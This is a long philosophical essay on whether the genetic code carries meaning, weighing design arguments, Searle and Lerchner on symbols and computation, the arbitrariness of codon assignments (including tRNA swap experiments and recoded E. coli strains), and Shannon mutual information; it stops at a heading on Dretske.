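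The main weakness of the argument as it stands is that it uses "code" in two senses. Biologists call DNA a code because of the codon table, whereas philosophers who say that a code assigns meanings have codes like Morse in mind. If the argument uses the biologists' sense throughout, a code need not assign meanings, so the second premise is false. If it uses the philosophers' sense, the first premise, that DNA is a code, is the point in dispute, and Nirenberg's experiments did not establish it. Defenders of the argument need a further reason to think that codons have meanings, or that the codon table could not exist without a mind.

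### From a code to a designer

Gitt's *In the Beginning Was Information* ranks information in levels, from the statistics of the symbols up to the purpose of the sender, and states as an empirical law that every code results from a mental process. Meyer's *Signature in the Cell* (2009) argues more cautiously. It compares the possible causes of the first genes and argues that intelligence is the best explanation, because it is the only cause we have seen produce long sequences whose function depends on their order. This argument does not require codons to mean anything to a reader. Meyer thinks genes are comparable to written text because most rearrangements would ruin either one.

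Others argue that the code needs a mind because the system depends on itself. In the blog post *The DNA Code was Designed; the Decoder is the Code*, Bishop notes that the enzymes that load transfer RNAs put the code into effect, but are proteins, which the cell makes using that code. Bishop infers that code and decoder "had to arrive simultaneously and completely functional", and calls an unguided origin logically incoherent, which is a much stronger claim than calling it improbable.

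The parts do depend on each other, but it doesn't follow that they arrived together. Programmers often write a compiler, the program that turns source text into machine instructions, in the same language it compiles. Each version compiles the next, and the first one came from a simpler tool that nobody uses any more. The example shows only that a circular dependence can start from something outside the loop. It isn't evidence against design in cells, because compilers have designers.

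For the cell, the simpler tool may have been RNA. The part of the ribosome that joins amino acids together is RNA, and chemists have selected in the laboratory small RNA molecules that can load amino acids onto transfer RNAs without any protein. How the code grew is conjecture. In *Protocode mats and living membranes*, Nesterov-Mueller and Schmidt develop a scheme in which three combinatorial rules generate all 64 codon assignments, starting from eight complementary pairs and passing through four earlier "protocodes". The scheme has to end at the table we already know, so reaching it is weak evidence that the code evolved this way. But one coherent route is enough to answer a charge of logical incoherence.

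Gitt and Meyer also both rely on an inductive argument that every code whose origin we know came from a mind, so the genetic code probably did too. The sample is large and includes Morse, ASCII and the Venter team's letter table, but it is badly skewed. We know a code's origin when somebody was there to record it, so a code that took shape over thousands of generations without witnesses could not have entered the sample. The honeybee dance may be such a code. A returning forager dances on the comb, and the angle of her run to the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. No bee invented this system. A design theorist can answer that the origin of bees is itself in dispute, but if every unwitnessed code is excluded for that reason, the sample contains only human codes because of how it was drawn.

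The same sample supports conclusions that design theorists would not want. Every known maker of codes has had a body and a brain, and has made its proteins using the genetic code. By the same reasoning, the maker of the genetic code already had a genetic code. The obvious reply is that making a code requires foresight and choice but not a body. That may be so, but no count of examples can establish what codes require, and the reply in effect repeats the third premise.

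Even if DNA had a designer, it would not automatically have meaning. A locksmith who designs a key to fit a lock makes two matching parts but writes no message. The Venter team made the DNA of the bacterial strain JCVI-syn1.0 and gave the triplets in its watermarks their meanings. But the team did nothing to make CUA add leucine in the bacterium's genes, which work in the same way as the natural genes they were copied from.

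### Searle on symbols and functions

In Searle's *Chinese room* thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him, by their shapes alone, which Chinese characters to hand back in response to the ones he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding. One reply was to put the room inside a robot with cameras and motors, so that the symbols have causal links to the world. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, restate his rejoinder that a camera only feeds more symbols into the room. (This is J. Mark Bishop, not the blogger.) They also point out that Searle thought brains were machines of the right sort to think, and that a machine with the same causal powers could think too.

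Like the man in Searle's Chinese room, a ribosome matches shapes by rule and understands nothing. But the characters in the room already have a meaning because Chinese speakers outside write the questions and read the answers, and a cell has no one outside it to play that role. The comparison illustrates that ribosomes don't understand codons, which few people would dispute, but leaves open whether a codon could have content that nothing understands.

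Searle's later argument bears on genes more directly. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he says that being a symbol is not a physical property. He remarks that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their motion matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. If matching a pattern were enough, the wall would be running WordStar. Since that is absurd, he concludes that something computes only when somebody treats its states as symbols. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, provided one may freely choose which physical state counts as which machine state.

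Searle treats functions in the same way. The heart makes blood circulate and also makes a thumping noise, and both are facts about causes. On his view, when we call circulation the heart's *function*, we add that we value survival. If we valued thumping above everything else, the heart's function would be to thump. It would follow that when we say "UAA is there to end the chain", we state that UAA causes a ribosome to release its chain and add something about what we value. Likewise, we would call the lost base in *dnaA* an error only because we value the bacterium's survival.

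The wall is a poor model for the codon table, however. The match between wall and WordStar holds for only one stretch of motion, and somebody has to construct it afterwards. A real word processor would have done something different if the user had pressed another key. Codons are like the word processor in this respect. If a mutation changes CUA to CCA, the cell adds proline instead of leucine, and we can predict this before it happens. Searle can accept this, class the whole table as chemistry, and still refuse to call it syntax. His case about functions is harder to answer, and it depends on whether natural selection can give a part a function without anyone valuing it.

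### Discretization, alphabetization and the melody

Lerchner starts from the usual definition of how a physical system carries out a computation. The system moves from physical state *p* to *p′*, while the computation moves from abstract state *A* to *A′*. A mapping *f* pairs physical states with abstract ones, and the system carries out the computation if *f* takes *p* to *A* and *p′* to *A′*. In a calculator, *p* might be a pattern of voltages and *A* the number 7.

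He asks where the mapping *f* exists. The voltages are in the calculator, but he holds that the number 7 is a concept, and that concepts exist only in a creature that has formed them by abstracting what stays the same across its own experiences. Because *f* links the voltages to the concept, he concludes that it must also exist in that creature. His mapmaker must therefore first form concepts and then arbitrarily pair physical tokens with them.

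To support this, Lerchner separates two processes that engineers tend to treat as one. *Discretization* is a physical system's settling into one of several stable conditions, as a transistor does when it holds at five volts. This happens without anyone's help and suppresses noise. *Alphabetization* is the assignment of those conditions to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, which Lerchner says only the mapmaker can do. When a voltage drifts from 2.0 to 2.1, the wire changes physically but the computation doesn't, because the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol. Similarly, an analogue clock's gears turn, but the position of its hands means three o'clock only because people have paired angles with times.

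His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of stable voltages. Under one key the series is a melody, under another it is the same melody backwards, and under a third it is a list of stock market prices. If we divide the states more coarsely or finely, it is noise. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than another. He concludes that the mechanism supplies only the physical states, and a mapmaker must supply the alphabet for reading them.

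Lerchner concludes that experience comes before concepts, and concepts before computation, so no computation can produce experience. He allows that a machine might be conscious because of what it is physically made of, but never because of the program it runs.

The weak point is the claim that concepts require experience. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the critic Alex Bogdan, who says that Lerchner assumes this and so "risks deciding the issue by definition." The reply adds that if making the map is a physical process, as Lerchner says, then the mapmaker is presumably a part of the brain, and another system might do what that part does. Lerchner's paper tries to answer both objections in advance. He denies that the mapmaker is a decoder in the head, and says it is the entire organism. He also says that a program that sorts pictures into clusters has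 no concept of red, because a cluster is only an address in a space of numbers unless an experience of red anchors it. This explains the requirement but gives someone who doubts it no reason to accept it.

### The codon UGA

Much of the melody argument applies to a strand of messenger RNA. The amino acids specified by the earlier example, AUGCUAUGGUAA, depend on where a ribosome starts reading. The Venter team's letter table would instead turn the DNA version into text. Nothing about the strand alone favours any of these readings.

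But a strand in a cell is never on its own. In *E. coli*, as in most organisms, UGA ends the protein chain. In *Mycoplasma*, the group that includes Venter's bacterium, UGA adds tryptophan instead, because those cells have a transfer RNA that pairs with UGA, an enzyme that loads it with tryptophan, and no release factor for UGA. As a result, biologists who move *Mycoplasma* genes into *E. coli* often get proteins that end early.

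The genetic code may be an alphabet without a mapmaker, or it may be only discretization. Lerchner says that an alphabet requires somebody to treat physically different states as one interchangeable symbol. *E. coli* does something very like this when it responds in the same way to UGA, UAA and UAG. *Mycoplasma* groups the codons differently, responding in the same way to UGA and UGG. Lerchner's picture of a continuous world that has to be cut into pieces also fits badly here, because a wire can carry any voltage between zero and five volts, but RNA has no base halfway between G and A.

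Discretization cannot fully account for the difference between the two bacteria, because Lerchner defines it as a property of the physical token, and the token is the same in both. Only the machinery around it differs. He would not call the cell's sorting alphabetization either, since tryptophan is a chemical and not a concept, and no enzyme takes UGA to *be* anything. He can consistently say that the sorting is just more physics. But then sorting tokens into a finite set of types, with results that depend on who or what does the sorting, does not need experience. Experience would be needed only for meaning in the full sense, and the claim that physics cannot supply an alphabet would be true only because "alphabet" had been defined to include such meaning.

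Lerchner makes the position harder to hold when he writes that the organism does not choose how to divide its environment. Its metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states, he says, and the living subject enacts the alphabet by living. Loading a transfer RNA is part of metabolism, since it uses up ATP. If metabolic filtering is enough to make an alphabet, a bacterium has one, and the genetic code needs an organism but not a mind. If the organism must also have experiences, and bacteria have none, then metabolism isn't what makes the alphabet, since bacteria sort their codons without experience.

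He could also say that bacteria do have experiences. Bishop and Nasuto come close to this. They treat consciousness as an intrinsic property of living organisation, and cite experiments on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when jolted and gradually stops contracting if the jolts repeat. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026), a preprint that accepts Lerchner's argument in full, adds three conditions for being a mapmaker. One is operational closure, which in this tradition means roughly that a system's processes produce and sustain one another. The dispute is over whether a cell could meet such conditions without being conscious.

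On that option, every stretch of DNA would have a mind behind it, the cell's own. This would not help a design theorist, since any bacterium alive today is built from proteins that it or its ancestors made by translation. It would also conflict with Lerchner's order, in which experience comes before symbols, because the cell would depend for its existence on the symbols it was supposed to have made.

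The uracil experiment raises another problem for Lerchner. Nirenberg and Matthaei used the contents of broken *E. coli* cells, so translation continued with no living bacterium in the tube. Lerchner could reply as he does about computer chips, where he says earlier mapmakers built the alphabet into the hardware. A cell extract might likewise inherit its mapping from the bacteria it came from. But once an alphabet can keep working after its maker has gone, the argument depends on how the mapping first arose, and natural selection is a candidate as well as a mind.

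### Labels and causes

Ma and Kanai's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026) accepts Lerchner's melody example but denies that it supports his conclusion. The paper distinguishes between the kinds of choice a person makes in describing a system. People can label the system's states however they like, because calling a series of voltages a tune or a share price makes no difference to what the device will do. A scientist also has to decide where the system ends, which variables to track and which interventions count. Those decisions involve theory, but they can turn out wrong, because they lead to predictions about what will happen when someone changes a variable. Once they are made, Ma and Kanai say, the system's own dynamics determine how finely to divide its states, for instance by which division best predicts the effects of interventions.

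Their test is easy to apply to UGA. If a printer swapped "stop" and "tryptophan" in every textbook, *E. coli* would go on making the same proteins. But if *E. coli* has a transfer RNA that carries tryptophan and pairs with UGA, as some mutant strains do, some of its ribosomes continue past the place where they would otherwise stop. Unlike a change of names, the belief that every cell treats UGA as a stop leads to false predictions about *Mycoplasma*, where UGA codes for tryptophan.

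This argument defends the codon table as a fact about cells. It doesn't show that codons have meanings, and Ma and Kanai don't claim that it does, since their subject is what sort of computation could matter to consciousness. They also admit that their result depends on first choosing a boundary and a set of variables, and that nature doesn't determine this choice. Applied to genes, their argument supports Stegmann, who keeps the word "code" but doesn't take it to imply meaning. It doesn't directly support the view that codons mean something without a mind.

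Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against this sort of answer. They borrow the example of a logic gate, a component with two inputs and one output. The voltages are fixed, but what the gate computes depends on which voltage we count as "true".

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with 5 V as true | Reading with 0 V as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
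| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

On the first reading the gate computes AND, and on the second it computes OR. Bishop and Nasuto concede that bigger circuits allow fewer consistent readings, but maintain that more than one always remains. They use this point against the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who thinks natural selection settles what an evolved mechanism computes. They answer that selection favours useful mechanisms, and that the same useful mechanism will support several incompatible computational descriptions.

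The codon table, though, corresponds to the voltage columns, not the truth-value columns. "CUA adds leucine" relates one molecule to another, as "5 V and 5 V give 5 V" relates one voltage to another, and it contains no "true" or "false" to swap. The gate example therefore supports Searle's view that calling codons *symbols* goes beyond the chemistry, but it doesn't show that the table itself depends on an observer.

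Kanai sums up his position as "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Bishop and Nasuto reply that systems with the right causal organisation form a type, that types are abstract, and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to the type. But leucine and stars are types too, so the same reasoning would make them depend on somebody's decision, and stars existed before there were people to name them.

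Their other reply is that two systems could share a causal organisation while only one of them was alive and had something to lose. Drawing on the psychologist Mark Bickhard, they hold that a living thing's internal state is correct if acting on it helps to keep the organism going, and incorrect if it doesn't, without an outside observer having to decide this. If that is right, Lerchner's own defenders have supplied a standard that doesn't come from an interpreter, and a bacterium seems to meet its conditions. They also allow that a plain statement of function, such as that a process helps an organism survive, may hold without an external interpreter, which Searle would deny.

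By this measure, the fatal loss of a base from *dnaA* was an error for the bacterium itself, but the eight harmless base changes that the Venter team also listed as errors were not errors.

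## Whether the genetic code is arbitrary

Human codes depend on convention. Morse code represents the letter A with a dot and a dash, but another pattern would have worked just as well. People who compare codons to words usually say the same of the pairing between the codon CUA and the amino acid leucine. But biologists and philosophers have meant several things by "arbitrary", and evidence that the genetic code is arbitrary in one sense is often not evidence that it is arbitrary in another.

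### Alternatives, resemblance and accident

Planer and Kalkman (2021), in *Arbitrary Signals and Cognitive Complexity*, distinguish two senses of "arbitrary" that are easy to confuse because human language usually exemplifies both. A signal can be arbitrary because a different signal would have done the same job, or because it doesn't resemble what it stands for. The word "dog" is arbitrary in both senses, since "chien" works equally well and neither word resembles a dog. "Woof" and its French equivalent "ouaf" are arbitrary only in the first sense, since both imitate barking but either country could have adopted the other's word.

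Codons seem to be arbitrary in two ways. CUA does not resemble leucine, and a cell with different transfer RNAs could pair it with another amino acid. A chemical system could also be arbitrary in only the second way. In the codeless world that Godfrey-Smith imagined, connector molecules copy protein genes directly, so a gene resembles its product perfectly. Yet a connector that binds leucine in the gene and a free valine on its other side seems chemically possible.

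In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that the codon table might be a *frozen accident*. Chance fixed many of the assignments, on this view, and once cells had many proteins the assignments could hardly change, because a cell that began to add proline at CUA would alter a large share of its proteins at once. This is a claim about the code's history, and it implies that many other codes would have worked as well. Lean (2019), in *Chemical Arbitrariness and the Causal Role of Molecular Adapters*, distinguishes it from the claim that chemistry permits other codes. If natural selection improved the code, other codes must have been possible, since selection needs variants to work on. Evidence that the code is unusually good therefore counts against Crick's suggestion but not against the claim that chemistry permits other codes.

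### Monod's gratuity and Lean's adapters

Jacques Monod called this chemical freedom *gratuité*, or gratuity. His example was the *E. coli* genes for digesting lactose. A protein called the lac repressor sits on the DNA near these genes and blocks their transcription. When lactose is present, a sugar that the cell makes from it binds to another part of the repressor, which changes shape and lets go of the DNA. The repressor connects lactose with these genes because it has one site for the sugar and another for the DNA, and no chemical law requires that connection. Biologists can also switch the genes on with IPTG, a synthetic compound that fits the repressor but that the bacterium cannot digest. Monod thought proteins like this allowed evolution to connect almost any cause with any effect, so that organisms seem to "transcend the laws of chemistry".

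Stegmann proposed a more exact definition of arbitrariness in 2004, which Lean quotes. Roughly, a relation between two molecules is chemically necessary for a result if the result requires it *and* a principle of chemistry explains why. Otherwise it is arbitrary with respect to that result. In transcription, an RNA base must be complementary to the DNA base that specifies it because of how bases bond. In translation, only the codons CAC and CAU specify histidine, but that is because of the transfer RNAs that cells happen to have. No principle of chemistry requires a codon for histidine to resemble CAC.

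Lean points out that whether a process counts as arbitrary depends on which alternatives one allows. If some cells transcribed DNA using go-betweens like transfer RNAs, an A in the DNA could specify any base in the RNA. If this counts as transcription, transcription is arbitrary too, and one could probably invent a similar alternative for every other process in the cell.

To avoid this, Lean looks at the actual mechanism. On his account, a relation is arbitrary if it depends on an *adapter*, a molecule that links two things that would otherwise be unconnected. The adapter has to be an *intermediate* cause, so that the first thing affects the second only through it. If we could control which transfer RNA entered the ribosome, we would control the next amino acid whatever the codon was. RNA polymerase, by contrast, is a *cooperating* cause. Transcription needs it, but nothing we did to it would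 make the DNA sequence irrelevant to the RNA sequence.

Lean's account has to answer an objection that Godfrey-Smith raised in *Information, Arbitrariness, and Selection* (2000). A hormone looks like an arbitrary signal because it could have many different effects, depending on the receptors it meets, whereas an enzyme's effect seems to follow from its structure. But the hormone also acts on its receptor because of its structure, and the difference may only be that we followed the hormone's effects further. Any long causal chain will look arbitrary if we compare only its two ends.

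A chain of enzymes that turns one substance into a second, a third and a fourth is a hard case for Lean, because the second and third are intermediate causes, but nobody would call them adapters. He replies that they are products on a production line, not part of its machinery, but admits that this difference is hard to express in purely causal terms. In a footnote he suggests that intermediate products, unlike adapters, pass on their material. This criterion works for translation, since a transfer RNA does not become part of the protein. It works less well for a row of dominoes, where the middle ones pass on no material but are hardly adapters.

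Transfer RNAs, unlike dominoes, have a set of alternatives. Each kind of transfer RNA links certain codons with one amino acid, so changing one kind changes one entry in the codon table and leaves the rest of the machinery working. A domino can only pass on the fall or fail to. Arbitrariness in this sense requires more than a long causal chain, and one can test for it by changing the transfer RNA.

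### Changing the amino acid on a transfer RNA

Crick and the biochemist Mahlon Hoagland had proposed that the position of an amino acid in a protein depends on the transfer RNA that carries it and not on the amino acid itself. Chapeville and colleagues (1962), in *On the role of soluble ribonucleic acid in coding for amino acids*, tested this by loading a transfer RNA normally and then changing its cargo. (Soluble RNA was the name at the time for transfer RNA.)

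They used cysteine, which differs from alanine only by an extra sulphur atom. A nickel catalyst removed the sulphur without breaking the amino acid's bond to its transfer RNA, leaving a hybrid that carried alanine but had the anticodon for cysteine. They gave the hybrid to ribosomes from *E. coli* in a test tube, with an artificial messenger made only of U and G. This messenger contains UGU, a codon for cysteine, but no codon for alanine, since all four alanine codons begin with GC.

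A textbook from Macmillan summarises the results, which the team obtained by labelling the amino acids with radioactive carbon:

| What the ribosomes received | Did the label enter the protein chains? |
|---|---|
| Cysteine on its own transfer RNA | Yes |
| Alanine on its own transfer RNA | Hardly at all |
| Alanine on the transfer RNA for cysteine | Yes |

The second row shows that the ribosomes added alanine only when it arrived on the transfer RNA for cysteine, so they were not adding any available alanine. A year later, von Ehrenstein, Weisblum and Benzer (1963), in *The Function of sRNA as Amino Acid Adaptor*, found the same result when ribosomes made haemoglobin, so it did not depend on the artificial messenger.

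Ribosomes can accept more unusual building blocks than alanine. *Genetic Code Expansion*, a history of attempts to add new amino acids to proteins, describes a 1967 experiment in which they accepted the mirror image of ordinary tyrosine. In later work, ribosomes joined building blocks by a different type of chemical bond.

The 1962 result shows that one can change which amino acid a codon adds without changing the codon or the ribosome. But the team altered only molecules in a tube, and it would take other evidence to show that a living cell could work with a different codon table.

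### Variant and rebuilt codes

Some of that evidence comes from natural exceptions to the standard table. In *Mycoplasma*, UGA adds tryptophan, and in the yeast *Candida albicans*, CUG usually adds serine instead of leucine. Human cells use two tables, because mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its chemical energy, have their own DNA and transfer RNAs. In human mitochondria, UGA adds tryptophan, and AUA adds methionine instead of isoleucine. Human mitochondrial DNA specifies only thirteen proteins, so a change in its table would have disturbed far fewer proteins than a change in the table for the main genome. That fits Crick's explanation of why the code froze.

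Engineers have now deliberately changed the genetic code, as these lineages did by chance. They start by *recoding* the genome, replacing every instance of one codon with a synonym, such as the serine codon UCG with AGC. The proteins stay the same, but the replaced codon is now unused.

| Organism | What the engineers removed | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Syn61, a strain of *E. coli* | Two serine codons and one stop | 2019 |
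| Syn57, a strain of *E. coli* | Four serine codons, two alanine codons and one stop | 2025 |
| Ochre, a strain of *E. coli* | Two of the three stops | 2025 |
| *Chlamydomonas*, a green alga | Thirteen codons, from some of the genes in its chloroplast | 2026 |

Zimmer (2025) reports in the New York Times that Syn61's survival encouraged its makers, in Cambridge, to remove more codons, in a race with a group at Harvard. To make Syn57, they changed more than 101,000 codons in a genome of four million bases, which they had to build from scratch, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*. Work on the alga is at an earlier stage. In *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues (2026) recoded genes that make up about 20% of the chloroplast's protein-coding sequence,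 and the cells could still photosynthesise.

Recoding alone doesn't show that the code is arbitrary, because it follows the standard table: AGC can replace UCG only because both already add serine. Reassigning the codons that recoding frees gives stronger evidence. In *Sense Codon Reassignment Enables Viral Resistance and Encoded Polymer Synthesis* (2021), Robertson, Funke and colleagues report deleting the transfer RNAs and release factor that served the three codons missing from Syn61. The bacteria could then no longer translate genes that used those codons, and they resisted viruses. *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism* explains the connection. Almost every organism uses the same table, so a host can normally make a virus's proteins. The viral genes were chemically unchanged in the altered bacteria, but the molecules that would have matched some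 of their codons were missing. Robertson and colleagues then supplied new pairs of transfer RNAs and loading enzymes, which put amino acids that cells don't normally use at the free codons.

Ochre reassigns two stop codons. Grome, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering a genomically recoded organism with one stop codon*, began with a strain that had lost its UAG codons and replaced its 1,195 UGA stops with UAA. They could not yet give UGA a single new meaning, because a release factor still recognised it and the transfer RNA for tryptophan sometimes paired with it, so they altered both molecules. In Ochre, UAA ends the protein chain, UGG adds tryptophan, and UAG and UGA add two different synthetic amino acids.

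These strains also show how hard the code is to change. Before the Cambridge group could give seven codons new uses, it had to rewrite 101,000 places in the genome that relied on the old uses. The change was chemically possible, but a bacterium could hardly have made it in one step.

### Evidence that the code is not a pure accident

If chance alone had assigned amino acids to codons, the real code should limit the damage from a single wrong base about as well as a random code would. Biologists have tested this. The leucine codon CUA, for example, can change into nine other codons by one substitution. Four of them (CUU, CUC, CUG and UUA) still add leucine. AUA and GUA add isoleucine and valine, which are oily like leucine and often work in its place. The other three add proline, glutamine and arginine, which are much less similar to leucine.

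To turn this into a score, one takes a number for each amino acid's polarity, which is roughly its affinity for water. On a standard scale, leucine and isoleucine are both 4.9, valine is 5.6, proline 6.6, glutamine 8.6 and arginine 9.1. Squaring the difference from leucine for each of the nine changes and averaging gives

(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.49 + 2.89 + 13.69 + 17.64) ÷ 9 ≈ 3.9.

A code's overall score is the average over all its codons, and a lower score means that errors do less harm.

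In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the real genetic code with a million random ones. Each random code kept the real blocks of synonymous codons but shuffled the twenty amino acids among them. When they gave more weight to the most common kinds of error, only one of the million scored better than the real code.

The figure depends on choosing polarity as the measure. In *Early Fixation of an Optimal Genetic Code*, Freeland, Knight and colleagues (2000) instead measured similarity by how often one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. They again found the real code at or near the best possible, provided that the alternatives respected some plausible biological limits. But this measure may be partly circular, because the code itself determines which amino acids a single mutation can swap. Also, a code that beats nearly all random codes isn't necessarily the best.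 There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle twenty amino acids among twenty blocks, so even if only one in a million is better than the real code, there are trillions of better codes.

Error tolerance also does not require that whole codes competed until the best one won. Sella and Ardell, in *The Coevolution of Genes and Genetic Codes*, review mathematical models in which genes and codes evolve together. Errors are common in these models, and codes with much of the real code's redundancy and error tolerance readily emerge. The organisation of these codes is not accidental, even though it does not result from a search among finished codes.

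Some assignments may also have begun with a chemical attraction. Chemists can search huge pools of random RNA for molecules that bind a chosen amino acid. If those that bind arginine tend to have arginine codons at the point of contact, the codons may once have bound their amino acids directly. Knight and Landweber, in *Guilt by association*, defend this claim for arginine but acknowledge that it is controversial. Arginine is also a difficult test case because six of the 64 codons specify it, so about one triplet in eleven would match by chance.

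If arginine was first matched to its codons because it bound to them directly, those codons would be a little like the word "cuckoo", which started as an imitation of the bird's call. They would still be arbitrary in Lean's sense, since arginine no longer touches its codon in the ribosome and arrives on a transfer RNA that could have carried something else. Many biologists now think that chance, tolerance of errors and early chemistry all shaped the table, though nobody has settled how much each contributed. Few defend the view that it was purely an accident, but engineered bacteria have shown that other codes are possible.

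### From arbitrariness to meaning

John Maynard Smith based his view that genes are symbols mainly on natural selection, but he also cited the arbitrariness of the code. Sahotra Sarkar doesn't think genes have meaning in the way sentences do, but he argued that DNA encodes proteins because the codon table could have evolved differently and because one can learn the same things from the sequence on paper as from the molecule. He claimed that no other factor in development met these conditions.

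Stegmann (2009), in *DNA, Inference, and Information*, describes non-genetic factors whose effects are also arbitrary. In the early embryo of a flowering plant, the hormone auxin builds up in one of the first two cells. That cell becomes the embryo proper, and the other becomes a supporting stalk. Auxin has this effect by promoting the transcription of certain genes. A protein that made it block transcription could have evolved, and then high auxin would have produced the stalk. The response of *Proserpinaca palustris*, a marsh plant, to day length is arbitrary too. It grows feathery leaves when days are short and broader ones when days are long and its shoots are in the air, but under different selection pressures it might have evolved the opposite response. So if arbitrariness gave genes meaning, short days would mean "grow feathery leaves". One could accept that, but then meaning would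 no longer distinguish genes from day length.

According to Artiga, Stegmann had already held in 2004 that the code is arbitrary but that this doesn't give genes semantic information. Michael Wheeler thinks that talk of coding requires *homuncularity* as well as arbitrariness. Roughly, the system must consist of parts that do separate jobs and use one another's products. Protein synthesis meets both conditions, but he concludes that messenger RNA, not DNA, does the coding, because the arbitrary step comes after transcription.

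Others move from arbitrariness to meaning with less argument. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, ask how meaningless molecules could "create semantically meaningful code". Their answer requires a mapping that separates information from its immediate physical function, machinery that carries out the mapping, and a loop in which the information specifies the machinery. The loading enzymes show that this loop exists, and it helps explain why the code is so hard to change. But all three conditions are causal, so a cell could meet them whether or not CUA was *about* leucine, unless "symbolic" already means more than "linked through a replaceable part".

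Meaning doesn't require arbitrariness either. A photograph can be of somebody because light from their face formed it, and a map can be wrong about a coastline even though its shapes resemble the land.

In 1969 the American philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, and would have exchanged for another if the others had. Driving on the right is an example. A gene that contains CUA works only because the cell adds leucine at CUA in its other genes too, and a different table would have worked if every gene had been suited to it. To that extent, Crick's frozen accident resembles a convention. But genes have no expectations of one another. Bacteria keep to the table because most of those that departed from it died, not because they can foresee the harm, as drivers can foresee a collision.

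In Ochre, choosing an assignment and carrying it out were separate steps. Engineers at Yale decided which amino acid UGA should add, much as the Venter team assigned characters to the triplets in its watermarks. The Venter team only had to draw up a table, but the Yale team's decision had no effect until they changed the molecules that respond to UGA. The cells now need people to supply the synthetic amino acids but not to know the code, and would use the amino acids in the same way if every record of the project were lost.

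A mind can therefore choose an assignment without doing the reading, and in *Mycoplasma* no mind chose it at all. Neither case settles whether an assignment can be right or wrong. In the 1962 experiment, ribosomes put alanine where UGU codes for cysteine. The resulting chain was wrong by the standard table but exactly what the experimenters wanted, and every molecule in the tube behaved as it normally does. The swap was possible because the pairing could have been different, but that does not make either amino acid the correct one.

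## Information as correlation

Cells nearly always translate the codon CUA as leucine, whether or not leucine is the *correct* amino acid for it. Someone who knows the codon can therefore predict the amino acid, and someone who knows the amino acid can narrow down the codon. Some accounts of genetic information start from this correlation alone. It holds whether or not anybody knows about it, and the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication gives an exact way to measure it.

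### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon wanted to know how efficiently one can send messages over a noisy line, and he deliberately left their meaning out of the theory. His basic quantity is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. If all 64 codons are equally likely, a codon has an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits, or two bits for each base. Entropy measures uncertainty, but nobody has to be in doubt, because the probabilities can be frequencies, such as how often each codon turns up in a cell's messenger RNA.

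*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that X still has once we know Y. To apply this to translation, we assume that all codons are equally likely and that ribosomes make no mistakes. The codons fall into 21 groups, one for each amino acid and one for the stop codons. A group of *n* codons has probability n/64, so it adds (n/64) × log₂(64/n) to the entropy of the outcome.

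| Codons in the group | Outcomes with a group of this size | log₂(64/n) | Contribution to the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Methionine, tryptophan | 6 | 2 × 1/64 × 6 = 0.188 |
| 2 | Nine amino acids, including histidine | 5 | 9 × 2/64 × 5 = 1.406 |
| 3 | Isoleucine, stop | 4.415 | 2 × 3/64 × 4.415 = 0.414 |
| 4 | Five amino acids, including proline | 4 | 5 × 4/64 × 4 = 1.250 |
| 6 | Leucine, serine, arginine | 3.415 | 3 × 6/64 × 3.415 = 0.960 |
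| | | | Total: 4.218 |

The outcome therefore has an entropy of about 4.22 bits. Knowing the codon removes all of this uncertainty, so the codon carries 4.22 bits of information about the outcome. The other 1.78 of the codon's six bits distinguish between synonymous codons and make no difference to the protein.

The calculation can also start from the protein. Before we know the amino acid, its codon has an entropy of 6 bits. Once we know it, an average of 1.78 bits remains, because leucine, for example, could have come from any of six codons. The amino acid therefore carries 6 − 1.78 = 4.22 bits about the codon, exactly as much as the codon carries about the amino acid. Mutual information is always symmetrical, so it gives no reason to call the codon the message and the leucine its meaning, rather than the reverse.

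The 4.22-bit figure also depends on how common each codon is. Wesp, Theißen and Schuster (2023), in *Statistical analysis of synonymous and stop codons in pseudo-random and real sequences*, calculated the entropy of the 21 outcomes for random sequences with different proportions of G and C. It peaks at 4.24 bits when 43.3% of the bases are G or C, and most fungi, plants and animals have between 35% and 50%. Inafuku, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023), in *The channel capacity of the ribosome*, found that a ribosome that makes one mistake in 10,000 codons can transmit at most 4.39 bits, if the codon frequencies are optimal. So 4.22 bits describes the codon table together with an assumption about how often cells use each codon, rather than an amount of something stored in the molecule.

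Inafuku and colleagues count any departure by the ribosome from the standard codon table as a mistake, but they had to put that table into their model themselves. Mutual information alone does not favour it over any other. If a cell loaded serine onto every transfer RNA for leucine, and leucine onto every transfer RNA for serine, most of its proteins would be useless, yet its codons would still carry 4.22 bits about its amino acids.

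### Dretske and information that cannot be false

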